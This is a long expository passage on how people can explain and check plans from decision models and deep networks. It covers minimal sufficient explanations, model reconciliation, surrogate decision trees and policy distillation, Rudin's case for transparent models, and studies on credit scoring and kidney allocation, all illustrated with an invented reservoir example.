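Two plans of a hundred steps each are hard to compare side by side. Bellman's equation doesn't help much either, because it reduces everything that may happen after the first step to a single number. An approver needs to know which later events account for that number.

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, recover those events by counting how often each is likely to occur. They work with rewards instead of costs. If λᵣ is the expected number of times that a policy leads to an outcome with reward r, discounted in the same way as the rewards, the policy's value is

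V = Σ λᵣ × r

Each term of this sum can become a sentence, such as "this action is likely to lead to a completed degree about 0.86 times". A sufficient explanation contains enough terms to prove that the recommended action beats every other action, and a minimal one contains the fewest terms that do so.

The proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. If E is the set of terms in the explanation, their combined value is

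V_E = Σ (i in E) λᵢ × rᵢ + Σ (j not in E) λⱼ × r_min

where r_min is the lowest possible reward of the kind in question. The explanation is sufficient if V_E is higher than the value of every other action followed by the best policy. To find the shortest one, their program ranks the terms by λ × (r − r_min), which is how much each term improves on the worst case. It then adds them from the top until the proof works.

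The two-day invented reservoir has four terms, with costs as negative rewards:

| Outcome under the best policy | Expected frequency | Reward each time | Improvement on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0.92 | 0 | 92 |
| Flood | 0.08 | −100 | 0 |
| A day without a release | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| A day with a release | 1.4 | −10 | 0 |

In the worst case, the town floods and the operator loses a unit of water on both days, for a value of −120. Adding the term for no flood raises this to −28, which is already better than the −32 for holding on Monday. The lower flood risk is therefore enough to justify Monday's release, even if the approver assumes that the operator will lose water on both days. If holding had a value of −25, the operator would also have to mention the chance of needing no release on Tuesday.

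Explanations therefore get longer as the alternatives get closer in value to the best action. Khan and colleagues found this in a program that recommends university courses, a problem with 117.4 million states. One term was enough for 134 of 182 starting states, and the other 48 needed two. The second-best action had on average 46% of the best one's value in the one-term cases and 81% in the two-term cases. In a second problem, prompting people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands, 382 starting states needed between two and six terms out of a possible 19. Once the policy had been computed, each explanation took about one second for courses and four for handwashing on an ordinary laptop of the time.

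Their wording can hide the comparison the proof depends on. By default, the program describes an outcome as more frequent than under any other action only if its frequency is at least twice the next highest, but a designer can change that margin. In the invented reservoir, the chance of no flood is 0.92 after releasing on Monday and 0.68 after holding. The program would print that 0.92 is "as high as any other action", and the approver would not learn that holding quadruples the chance of a flood. Khan and colleagues later extended the program to show the same terms for an action the user prefers, which answers the approver's question much better.

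Discounting also makes the counts in explanations of long plans easy to misread. In one handwashing explanation, doing nothing now is likely to lead to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". The plan covers 100 steps, but with a discount factor of 0.95 the highest possible count is about 20. A carer who read 12.71 as an ordinary count would think that prompts were far more common than the model predicts. The number also doesn't show when the prompts would occur.

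Bertram and Wei (2018), in *Explainable Deterministic MDPs*, explain long plans more directly by tracing each action to particular rewards. Their method can show which rewards a policy will collect from a given state, and whether it will collect them once or repeatedly. It can also divide a map into regions according to the reward the policy ultimately leads to. However, the method requires every action to have a predictable result, all rewards to be positive, and every state to be reachable from every other. The problem of managing a reservoir before an uncertain storm, as usually formulated, meets none of these conditions.

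Students gave the course explanations a mixed reception. Khan and colleagues showed each of 37 computer science students three explanations. In 59% of the 111 responses, the student understood the explanation without further information, and in 71% it provided information that helped with the decision. Students at first disagreed with 26 recommendations and changed their minds about nine after reading the explanation. Nobody checked whether those changes were right, so this measures persuasion better than justification.

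In most of the other disagreements, the student cared about something outside the model, such as career plans or personal interests, so no selection of the model's terms could have answered the objection. Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that their method also cannot justify the transition probabilities or rewards. An approver can use a minimal sufficient explanation to find which probabilities and rewards matter most, then check those against the records.

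### Changing the listener's model instead of the plan

An approver may reject a plan because her model of the world differs from the operator's. Comparing costs under the operator's model won't resolve that disagreement. Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues developed model reconciliation, which looks for the smallest set of changes to the approver's model that would make the plan optimal in that model too.

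Suppose the approver of the two-day invented plan wants to hold on Monday. She differs from the operator on three points. She thinks that the gates can release both units on Tuesday, puts the chance that the storm keeps coming at 0.3 instead of 0.4, and counts a unit of water as 12 instead of 10. Under her model, waiting is clearly better, because the operator could release all the water after learning where the storm was going. The operator can work out what the approver would conclude after each possible correction:

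| What the approver changes | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of releasing on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2 | 21.6 |
| The storm's chance | 17.6 | 24.8 |
| The value of water | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| Both of these | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| Only the limit on the gates | 24.0 | 21.6 |

The shortest explanation is therefore that the gates can release only one unit a day. Arguing about the forecast and the price of water would take longer and would not convince the approver. A full description of the operator's model would, but she would have to find the relevant fact in it herself.

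To make this calculation, the operator has to know what the approver believes, but an approver rarely has a complete set of probabilities in mind. Krarup and colleagues note that earlier work on model reconciliation assumed that the planner knows or learns the person's model. They avoid this assumption by letting the user ask questions. The search also grows quickly, since 20 differences between two models allow over a million combinations of changes, but a program that tries the smallest sets first may stop early.

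The method can also treat a legitimate disagreement as an error. The approver's 12 for a unit of water might reflect a better understanding of what farmers need in the summer, in which case the operator should change her own model. The approver may also know facts that the operator doesn't, such as that a gate sticks or a channel has silted up. Even the smallest set of changes could mislead the approver if it leaves out another fact that would turn her against the plan again. The approver should therefore check the proposed change before accepting it.

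Reconciliation can also explain why no plan exists. Sarwar applies it to hybrid systems, tests it on warehouse automation and water-level monitoring, and uses irreducible infeasible sets to locate the conflict. Such a set contains requirements that cannot all be met together, but removing any one makes the rest compatible. In the invented reservoir, an approver might demand that two units leave the lake by Tuesday night and that none leave on Monday. The gates' limit of one unit a day makes it impossible to meet both demands, though any two of the three requirements are compatible. Once she sees all three, she can decide whether to give up one of her demands or look for another way to drain the lake.

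### Policies that come without a model of their effects

All these methods need to know what would happen after an action that the plan doesn't take. A policy learned by a deep network may not contain that information. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes Q-learning, a common way to learn a policy by trial and error. After each action, the program adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from action a in state s:

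Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The update uses observed results, so it doesn't need the probabilities of the next states. In large problems, a deep network can represent the estimates.

If such a network learned the invented two-day reservoir example perfectly, it would assign −22 to releasing on Monday and −32 to holding. The operator could tell the approver that holding is worse by 10. But she couldn't tell from those two numbers that holding adds 24 to the expected flood loss and saves 14 in water, or that the advantage of releasing on Monday depends on Tuesday's release. A network that outputs only the chosen action would not give her the difference of 10 either.

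van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, propose training a separate model to predict the results of actions if no explicit one exists. They turn the user's question into an alternative policy by adding a bonus Q_I to the learned values Q_t:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The bonus favours the actions the user suggested and fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative gradually returns to the learned policy. The program simulates both policies and reports differences in named outcomes, such as falling into a trap. It uses classifiers to recognise those outcomes, so the names may be inaccurate, as discussed earlier.

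In a survey by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people compared sample explanations for an agent crossing a small grid. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The researchers caution that the best single move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, which may have made explanations of one action seem trivial. The survey measured only preferences, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone judge a policy.

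The separate model adds another possible source of error. It may be unreliable for the actions an approver asks about, because a trained policy seldom takes them and the records may contain few examples. If the policy learned in a simulator, the operator can try the alternative there instead, provided the simulator represents the river well.

The choice of simulated future also matters. One option van der Waa and colleagues describe is to follow the most probable next state at every step. In the invented two-day reservoir example, the storm most probably turns aside, so that simulation shows no flood under either policy and makes Monday's release look like a waste of 10 units. The operator would have to simulate many storms to show the approver that 8% end in a flood under the plan and 32% if she holds the water.

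## Using a simple model to explain a deep network's plan

An operator who gets a plan from a deep network can use a simple model either to describe the network or to judge the plan. People often confuse these uses because a decision tree or a Bayesian network can do both.

To describe the deep network, the operator records its orders in many situations and fits a small model, called a surrogate, to those records. A good surrogate gives the same orders as the deep network, including the bad ones. To judge the plan, she builds an independent model from rainfall records and engineers' knowledge, without using the deep network's outputs. The Bayesian network for the invented reservoir is an independent model, so it can show whether a release is good but not how a deep network arrived at it.

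Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why describing a network well is not enough to learn about the world. Researchers test a network by comparing its predictions with what happened, and they test an explanation by comparing it with the network. Neither test compares the explanation with how the world works, so perfect scores on both would not show that the explanation is true of the world. Suppose a network predicts floods perfectly from sandbag sales, and a surrogate correctly reports this. Stopping those sales would still not prevent a flood. Oh and Jin allow that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but the hypothesis then needs evidence from elsewhere.

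### Agreement and regret

The usual measure of a surrogate's fidelity is how often it chooses the same action as the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) computes this on 20,000 recorded situations that played no part in fitting the surrogate:

fidelity = number of situations with the same action / number of situations tested

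A decision tree rarely matches a network's action exactly when the action is a continuous quantity, such as a volume of water. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore measures the average squared difference between the network's commands and the tree's. It also measures how often the tree keeps a system balanced for 1,000 steps, since a small average difference doesn't guarantee success.

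High agreement can be easy to achieve. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted surrogates to several networks that play video games. One of those networks chose the same action throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, so a rule that always gave that action would agree with it perfectly.

Agreement also counts every mismatch equally. Suppose a deep network for the invented reservoir orders the cheapest release in each of 100 situations. Surrogate A gives the same order in 95. In the other five, high inflow is very likely, and the network orders a full release while A orders none. Surrogate B agrees in only 80, but in the other 20 the two best actions cost almost the same.

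| Surrogate | Agreement | Chance of high inflow where it differs | Extra cost of each difference | Average extra cost per situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.90 | 42.5 | 2.1 |
| B | 80% | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The extra cost of following A would be about 21 times that of following B. An approver who relied on A would understand the network accurately in ordinary weather but badly misunderstand it in the storms that threaten the town.

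Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, measure regret relative to the network instead. Let V(s) be the total reward that the network's policy earns from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the total if someone takes action a first and follows the network afterwards. The loss from using the surrogate's action for one step is then

loss(s) = V(s) − Q(s, surrogate's action)

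The total reward lost by following the surrogate instead of the network provably equals the average loss over the states the surrogate reaches, multiplied by the number of steps.

They also construct a case in which choosing a policy by agreement gives the wrong one. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A turning near the left end leads to the largest reward, and the right end has a slightly smaller one. The best policy is to walk left and take the turning. Always going left differs from this policy at only one step but misses the turning and earns nothing, while always going right differs at almost every step and earns nearly the full reward.

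Low regret means only that the surrogate does about as well as the network. If the network's plan is poor, the plan from a surrogate with zero regret is equally poor.

### Rudin's argument against explaining afterwards

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong." A simple explanation that matched the network completely could replace it, so if people still need the network, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. Rudin would use a transparent model from the start, and she denies that it has to be less accurate.

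She adds that an explanation that agrees with a network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell whether a particular explanation is right can't trust it, and so can't trust the network either.

The operator can run the surrogate and the network on today's forecast and see whether they output the same release, so she knows when the surrogate has failed to predict the network. But two models can reach the same release through different internal steps. Counting agreements therefore measures only what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls behavioural faithfulness, a match in outputs, and not explanatory faithfulness, a match in the internal steps.

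Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not. Rudin suggests calling such surrogate models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

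In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a deep network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated electricity grid by choosing among 219 switching actions. They then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves (end points that each give an action) to the network. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. However, the network's choices depended mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree's depended mostly on how the equipment was connected. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network's choices would usually predict the right action but be wrong about why the network chose it.

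### Replies to Rudin

A surrogate can be accurate for one decision without covering the others. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) distinguishes global explanations, which cover every prediction a model makes, from local ones, which cover a particular prediction. Rudin's dilemma applies only to global explanations, because people with a perfect local explanation would still need the network for every other prediction.

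A local explanation of a deep network can be exact. If the network's units turn negative sums into zero, the network is linear within each of many small regions of its inputs. Near today's forecast, the network's release might be exactly 5 units plus 0.2 for each millimetre of expected rain. The operator can verify this formula and use it to say what would change the number. But the formula may not hold if the forecast changes by a few millimetres, and someone approving the whole policy would need thousands of such formulas. The formula also gives no reason to believe that 0.2 is the right amount.

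*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without describing a system's actual reasoning. Like Lipton, the paper notes that people's own explanations often don't match their reasoning. It also cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. In another, by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with an AI system and highlighted X-rays identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than the system alone.

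These are benefits, but neither result shows that the explanations were good reasons to believe a particular output. Hatherley and colleagues accept that an explanation alone may not justify an output, and suggest combining it with information about the system's design, training data and reliability. Most of the justification then comes from that information. They also cite Adebayo and colleagues' finding that some methods produce reassuring explanations even for untrained networks. An explanation that looks equally good for an untrained network is not evidence that a trained network's output is right.

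*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that transparent models are simplifications too. They simplify the world, whereas a surrogate simplifies a deep network, and people routinely accept imperfect models of the world. The invented reservoir example, for instance, treats every storm as either severe or mild. But the approver's question is about the world. She can check a doubtful entry in the Bayesian network against the records, whereas with a surrogate she has to check that it matches the deep network and then that the deep network is right about the river.

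Designing a model to be interpretable also does not guarantee that its explanations are accurate. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the example of attention, a mechanism that weights the parts of a network's input. Many people read these weights as explanations until researchers found that the weights often did not reflect how the model reached its output. The approver can avoid this problem by insisting on a model whose whole calculation she can repeat.

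Rudin's objection doesn't apply to an independent model, since nobody offers it as a description of the network. But a similar dilemma remains, because a model good enough to judge the plan might also be good enough to make it. Sometimes the independent model should make the plan, as in the invented one-storm reservoir example. In other cases, judging a plan can be much easier than finding one. A model that can calculate the expected cost of one 14-day schedule may be too slow to search all of the nearly five million possible ones. The network can then propose a schedule for the model to compare with the operator's own.

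### Distilling a network into a tree

Fitting a surrogate to a whole policy is called policy distillation. Bastani and colleagues developed a widely used method, VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Run the network in a simulator and record each state with the network's action.
2. Give each state a weight equal to the difference in value between the network's choice and the worst action there.
3. Draw states from the records, with higher-weighted states more likely to come up, and fit a decision tree to them.
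4. Run the tree in the simulator. For each state it reaches, record what the network would have done, and add this to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The weight is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions. In the invented two-day reservoir, suppose water was released on Monday and the storm is still coming on Tuesday. Holding the water on Tuesday costs 75 and releasing it costs 30, so the weight is 45. The weight of Monday's decision is only 10. If the tree can have only a few branches, fitting will tend to get Tuesday's decision right first.

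Step 4 matters because a surrogate's mistakes accumulate. If the tree releases too little water one day, the lake is fuller the next, perhaps fuller than it ever was under the network's control. Records of the network's behaviour contain no examples of what to do at such a level.

The weights are a rough guide when there are more than two actions. After a warning on saturated soil, the one-storm reservoir has a weight of 18.5 because releasing nothing would be a serious mistake, but confusing a partial release with a full one would make the result only 0.7 worse. If a network provides only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities instead of values, which treats a confident choice as an important one.

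For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues obtained a tree with 769 nodes, counting tests and leaves, that matched the network's perfect score. A similar method that treated all mistakes equally needed 7,967 nodes. They also distilled a network for a simplified version of the game into a tree with 31 nodes, small enough for a program to check every starting position. The program found one where the paddle swings back and forth near the edge of the screen and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added a rule to fix this, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

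The network didn't fail from that position, but they couldn't tell whether it failed from others. A proof about a tree is therefore a good reason to use the tree, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the network.

### How readable the trees are

Following one decision through a large tree is easier than understanding the whole tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* reports trees with about 1,800 leaves and a depth of 15. A person could trace any action through at most 15 tests, but no approver would read all 1,800 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of VIPER. One can always compute the rules that led to an action, but people can't work through the deepest trees themselves.

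Even a short path through a decision tree may be meaningless if the inputs have no names. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted a tree to 16 quantities that a neural network had extracted from the screen of Ms. Pac-Man. One of the tree's decisions takes three tests, starting with whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A reader can carry out these tests but learns nothing from them about ghosts or pellets.

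### What the trees lose, and what they gain

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled existing networks into about 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and very small neural networks. The small policies almost always matched the original networks on simple control problems, but on average did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. The type of policy that best balanced performance and readability varied by task. It was a small neural network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong. Kohler and colleagues judged readability by a policy's running time and program length, and did not test whether people could follow the policies.

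Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report a similar pattern for trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Higher rewards are better, and the figures after the ± signs show the spread:

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| MountainCar (driving out of a valley) | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
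| LunarLander-v2 (landing a spacecraft) | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| HalfCheetah (running on two legs) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d (walking on two legs) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The tree lost 44% of the network's reward on HalfCheetah. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably the cause. Bastani and colleagues' tree lost only 4% on the same kind of task (4,014 against 4,189), but it had 9,757 nodes, nearly 5,000 of them leaves. They also started from a much weaker network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tree size.

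On LunarLander-v2 the tree did much better than the network. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted its training and that simplifying it helped. Whatever the cause, the tree must behave differently from the network, since identical behaviour would earn the same reward on average, and to that extent it describes the network less accurately.

The electricity grid shows the same effect. The tree's average reward was 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the network, and it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with the network's 37. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network was only partly trained and sometimes chose a poor action at random, while the tree always gave the same action in the same state. An operator might sensibly use this tree instead of the network, but would then have to justify the tree's plan on its own merits, including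 a trial in which the tree briefly loaded a line to more than 20% above its limit.

Pruning can make a tree easier to read, but the tree's performance doesn't decline steadily as leaves are removed. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored about 237 with 1,024 leaves, 164 with 126 leaves and 206 with 32. The spreads were between 91 and 150, so a few trials would not show reliably which tree was best.

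### Building the readable model into the network

Hybrid systems include a readable model from the start, so nobody has to fit one afterwards. In *Using Graphical Models as Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Le, Srivatsa and colleagues (2019) join a deep network to a Bayesian network and use the latter for explanations. They tested these Deep Explainable Bayesian Networks on image and text classification, not on plans, and found them about as accurate as models that give no explanations. The average accuracy of the explanations ranged from 68.3% to 84.8%, so at the lower end nearly a third were wrong. The Bayesian network can explain how its named variables affect a conclusion, but not how the deep network processed the image.

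In *Interpretable Robust Decision Making*, Cooper, Iyengar and Lin (2018) present DeepID, a method for making decisions. It keeps the graph of an influence diagram but replaces each node with a small neural network. For an uncertain variable, the network takes the parents' values and some random numbers and produces a possible value. For a decision, it takes what the decision maker knows and produces an action. Training first fits the networks for uncertain variables to those variables' probabilities, then adjusts the decision networks to maximize the average payoff.

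In their example, an agent tests an advanced nuclear reactor and then chooses between it and a conventional one. The graph shows that the choice depends on the test result. An analyst can make the test less reliable, or the agent more averse to risk, by changing only that part of the model. The graph therefore shows which quantities affect which others and what the agent is trying to achieve.

DeepID doesn't explain the calculation inside a node, but a user can estimate a node's probabilities by running the node repeatedly. If the invented reservoir had a DeepID node for inflow, the operator could enter a severe storm and saturated soil, run the node 10,000 times, and compare the share of high inflows with the 0.9 in her table. Cooper and colleagues prove that DeepID can approximate a large class of influence diagrams to any desired accuracy, but they don't prove that training will find the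 approximation, and they had not yet tested DeepID at a very large scale.

### Reading a disagreement as a probability

An ordinary deep network has no inflow node, but its orders can still imply a probability of high inflow. Suppose a deep network orders a full release from the invented reservoir when there has been a warning and the soil is saturated. The Bayesian network puts the chance of high inflow at 0.571 and favours a partial release.

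Suppose also that the deep network's training used the same costs and the same effects for each release, and that its order is the best one given its information. A full release is cheapest only when the chance of high inflow is above 0.6, so the order is right only if that chance is above 0.6. The network need not contain an estimate of this probability.

The operator and the approver can now discuss one probability instead of millions of weights. They can also work out which table entries would have to change to raise it above 0.6. Any one of these changes would be enough:

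| Entry in the invented example | Value used | Value that would justify a full release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe storm | 0.2 | above 0.229 |
| Chance of a warning before a mild storm | 0.2 | below 0.169 |
| Chance of high inflow from a severe storm on saturated soil | 0.9 | above 0.956 |
| Chance of high inflow from a mild storm on saturated soil | 0.2 | above 0.263 |

These changes are small, so it matters how much evidence supports each entry. If the false-alarm rate of 0.2 comes from ten false alarms in 50 mild storms, the true rate could easily be 0.15 or 0.25. The operator would need records of about 650 mild storms to distinguish 0.2 from 0.169 with reasonable confidence. Since the two releases differ by only 0.7 units in expected cost, the town can safely choose one without those records.

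The assumption about costs is essential. A network trained with a flood cost above 105 units instead of 100 would also order a full release at a probability of 0.571. The operator can't tell from the orders alone whether a network treats floods as 5% more likely or 5% worse, so she has to read the training objective, which people wrote and can show her. She also has to check the simulator, because a full release would have the lowest expected cost if the chance of a flood after high inflow and a partial release were above 0.313 instead of 0.3.

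The deep network may also have information that the Bayesian network lacks, such as the reading of a gauge upstream. Suppose the gauge reads high on half the days with a warning and saturated soil. The chance of high inflow could be 0.70 when the gauge reads high and 0.44 when it doesn't, which averages about 0.57. Then the Bayesian network's number is correct on average for such days, but the full release is still correct today because the gauge reads high.

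The operator can test this possibility by checking what the network orders on other days with a warning and saturated soil. If it orders a full release on all of them, the gauge can't account for the disagreement, because probabilities all above 0.6 can't average 0.571. If it orders a full release only when the gauge is high, she should add the gauge to the Bayesian network and recalculate.

The remaining possibility is that the network is wrong, perhaps because its training included few storms of this kind. In that case, the implied probability only measures how wrong the table would have to be for the order to make sense.

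### When an independent model supports the plan

An independent model explains why a plan is good if it ranks the network's action first and plausible errors in the model's entries would not change that ranking. After a warning alone, the invented model gives a partial release an expected cost of 22.9, against 27.1 for the next best action. If the deep network chooses a partial release, the approver has good reasons for it, whether or not the network's own computation was similar.

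The agreement supports the plan only if the simple model is independent of the network. If the operator lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.16 because that makes the network's full release the cheapest option, she has fitted her model to the network, and she could have fitted it to a bad order just as easily. The two models could also agree and both be wrong if they learned the effects of releases from the same records of years when operators released water only in emergencies.

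The model often supports only part of an order. After a warning on saturated soil, releasing nothing would cost 45.6 units, far more than the alternatives, so the model gives strong reasons to release water but none to prefer a full release to a partial one. An approver could still accept the full release, since by the model's figures it would cost the district only 0.7 units more.

The model contradicts the plan when no plausible correction to the model would make the network's action best. Suppose the network orders a full release when no warning is in effect and the soil is dry. The model gives this an expected cost of 25.3, against 5.1 for releasing nothing. The order would be right only if the chance of high inflow were above 0.6 instead of 0.064, or if a flood counted for more than nine times as much. The approver should refuse the release unless someone identifies a fact that the model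 leaves out, such as a failing dam upstream. She should also have an engineer check whether one of the network's sensors has jammed.

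## How much plan quality a transparent model gives up

If an approver requires a transparent model to make the plan, the plan may be worse than a deep network's. Researchers disagree about how much worse, and some deny that it has to be worse.

### A curve without data

In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. Its announcement included a graph in which methods that are easier to explain predict less accurately. Rudin objects that the graph isn't based on data and that neither axis has a scale. It also isn't clear which methods a version based on data should compare. She doubts anyone would think it fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network.

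Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, but her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age, income or rainfall. She argues that on well-prepared data of this kind, deep networks often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images, but thinks some kinds of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy.

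Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, her team worked with repair notes and with cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it, and its most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful inputs. This is Rudin's account of her own project. It's good evidence for using a readable model while preparing the data, but the team could still have trained a deep network on the cleaned data.

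### Why a simple model may do nearly as well

Rudin's explanation uses the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model in a class whose error is within a small margin ε of the best one's:

Rashomon set = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Many different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She developed the argument more formally with Semenova and Parr, but presents it as a theory of why simple, accurate models might exist in many fields, not as a guarantee that any particular field has one.

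Noise makes the set larger. Suppose a model is wrong about a share e of the true outcomes, and a share q of the recorded outcomes is itself wrong at random. The model will then disagree with the records in a share

q + (1 − 2q) × e

of cases, so noise shrinks the gap between any two models by a factor of 1 − 2q. In the invented reservoir, suppose a deep network is wrong about the inflow on 10% of days and a small model on 14%. With perfect records, the gap is 4 percentage points. If the gauge misrecords one day in five, the two models appear to be wrong on 26% and 28.4% of days, and the gap falls to 2.4 points. With a margin of 3 points, the small model is now in the Rashomon set.

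If the noise comes from the gauge, it only hides the difference between the models, because the small model still gets 14% of days wrong. If the inflow is partly unpredictable from the available inputs, the same formula applies, but the gap really is smaller because no model can predict the random part. An approver should therefore find out whether the uncertainty comes from the river or the gauge.

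Two models in the set can also give different releases for the same day. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the model they find easiest to interpret. But a model's overall accuracy can't justify one release over another, so the approver still has to check the entries behind the release figure.

Finding the simple model can be hard too. Rudin describes methods that search for the model with the lowest value of

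share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the accuracy one would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the cases. Older methods add rules one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. A newer program, CORELS, found the best list for arrest records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. It had three rules, which used only age, sex and previous offences, and Rudin reports that its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

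COMPAS uses more than 130 factors but isn't a deep network, so the comparison shows only that using more inputs doesn't necessarily improve a prediction. More inputs can even make matters worse in practice, because each one is another chance for a data-entry error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

### Credit, kidneys and hospital admissions

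Rudin's best-known example comes from the credit-scoring company FICO, which in 2018 challenged researchers to explain predictions of who would default on a loan. She and her colleagues entered a model that adds up contributions from named factors, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). Their later paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), reports an AUC of 0.806 for this model and 0.800 for a two-layer neural network. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid.

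The difference of 0.006 is much smaller than the reported spread of about 0.025, so it's best to call the result a tie. The team ran the comparison itself, so Rudin's warning that researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals applies here. The network was also very small by present standards.

A study of donated kidneys is more useful for judging plans because it measures the losses from decisions. American organisations offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, but some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them. An organisation can leave the queue to place a kidney faster, which is unfair to the patients it passes over. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the chance p that somebody would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They assigned a loss of 1 to staying in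 the queue when nobody accepted the kidney in time, and 0.5 to leaving the queue needlessly. The expected loss is then 1 − p for staying and 0.5p for leaving, so staying is better when p is above 2/3.

On 21,574 test kidneys, the most accurate model was right 81.5% of the time. It used boosted trees, a large number of decision trees whose outputs add up to one prediction, so it was opaque but not a deep network. A single decision tree was right 78.8% of the time. Pollack and colleagues then combined the single tree with 80 rules that they had extracted from a larger collection of trees. The combined system acted only when the whole uncertainty interval around p lay on one side of 2/3, and left the remaining kidneys to the boosted trees:

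| What the readable rules recommended | Share of kidneys | Average cost, boosted trees | Average cost, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets were confident and agreed | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Only the single tree was confident | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
| Only the extracted rules were confident | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Neither was confident, or they conflicted | 6.5% | 0.202 | Boosted trees decided |

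The rule system's total cost was 9.1% higher than the boosted trees'. That total includes the kidneys in the last row, which the boosted trees decided. For the kidneys that the rules decided, the extra cost was about 10%, and about two-thirds of it came from the two groups in which only one set of rules was confident. The rules added very little cost where both sets agreed.

A small percentage difference can still matter a great deal to patients. Of 2,738 discarded kidneys with reasonably good donor scores, the rules flagged 1,920 for faster placement and the boosted trees flagged 2,079, which is 159 more. Some of those 159 might have been discarded anyway.

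The study measured performance against past decisions, some of which may have been mistaken. Because the rules were readable, Pollack and colleagues could have an AI agent compare 113 of them with the medical literature. The agent suggested considering the opposite action for eight rules, six of which concerned acute kidney injury. Doctors would still have to review those suggestions. But finding a mistaken rule doesn't raise an accuracy score based on past decisions, and correcting the rule would lower it.

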